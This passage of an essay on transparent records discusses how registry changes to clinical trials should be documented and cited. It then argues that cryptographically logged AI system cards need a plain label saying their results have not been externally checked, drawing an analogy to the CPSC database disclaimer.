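Publishers can protect themselves by recording the reason for a change when they make it, along with who found the error and which conclusions it affects. Critics should quote that reason even if they dispute it. They should also avoid ranking publishers by how often they make changes, because this would favour publishers who leave their mistakes uncorrected. In the German study, 47 percent of industry-sponsored trials had changes within the registry, compared with 14 percent of other trials. Holst and colleagues suggest that this could mean companies were more transparent and kept their entries more up to date.

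### Treating an intact record as a true one

An AI company that had logged its system card could advertise its test results as "cryptographically verified". This would be true of the text, but many customers would assume somebody had checked the results.

People may similarly mistake a report on the CPSC's website for a government finding, so the law requires the agency to tell users clearly that it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the database's contents. A logged system card should have an equally plain label, such as "This text has not changed since 4 May 2026. Nobody outside the company has checked the results." If a laboratory later repeats one of the tests, the company can name the laboratory and the test on the label and keep the warning for the rest.
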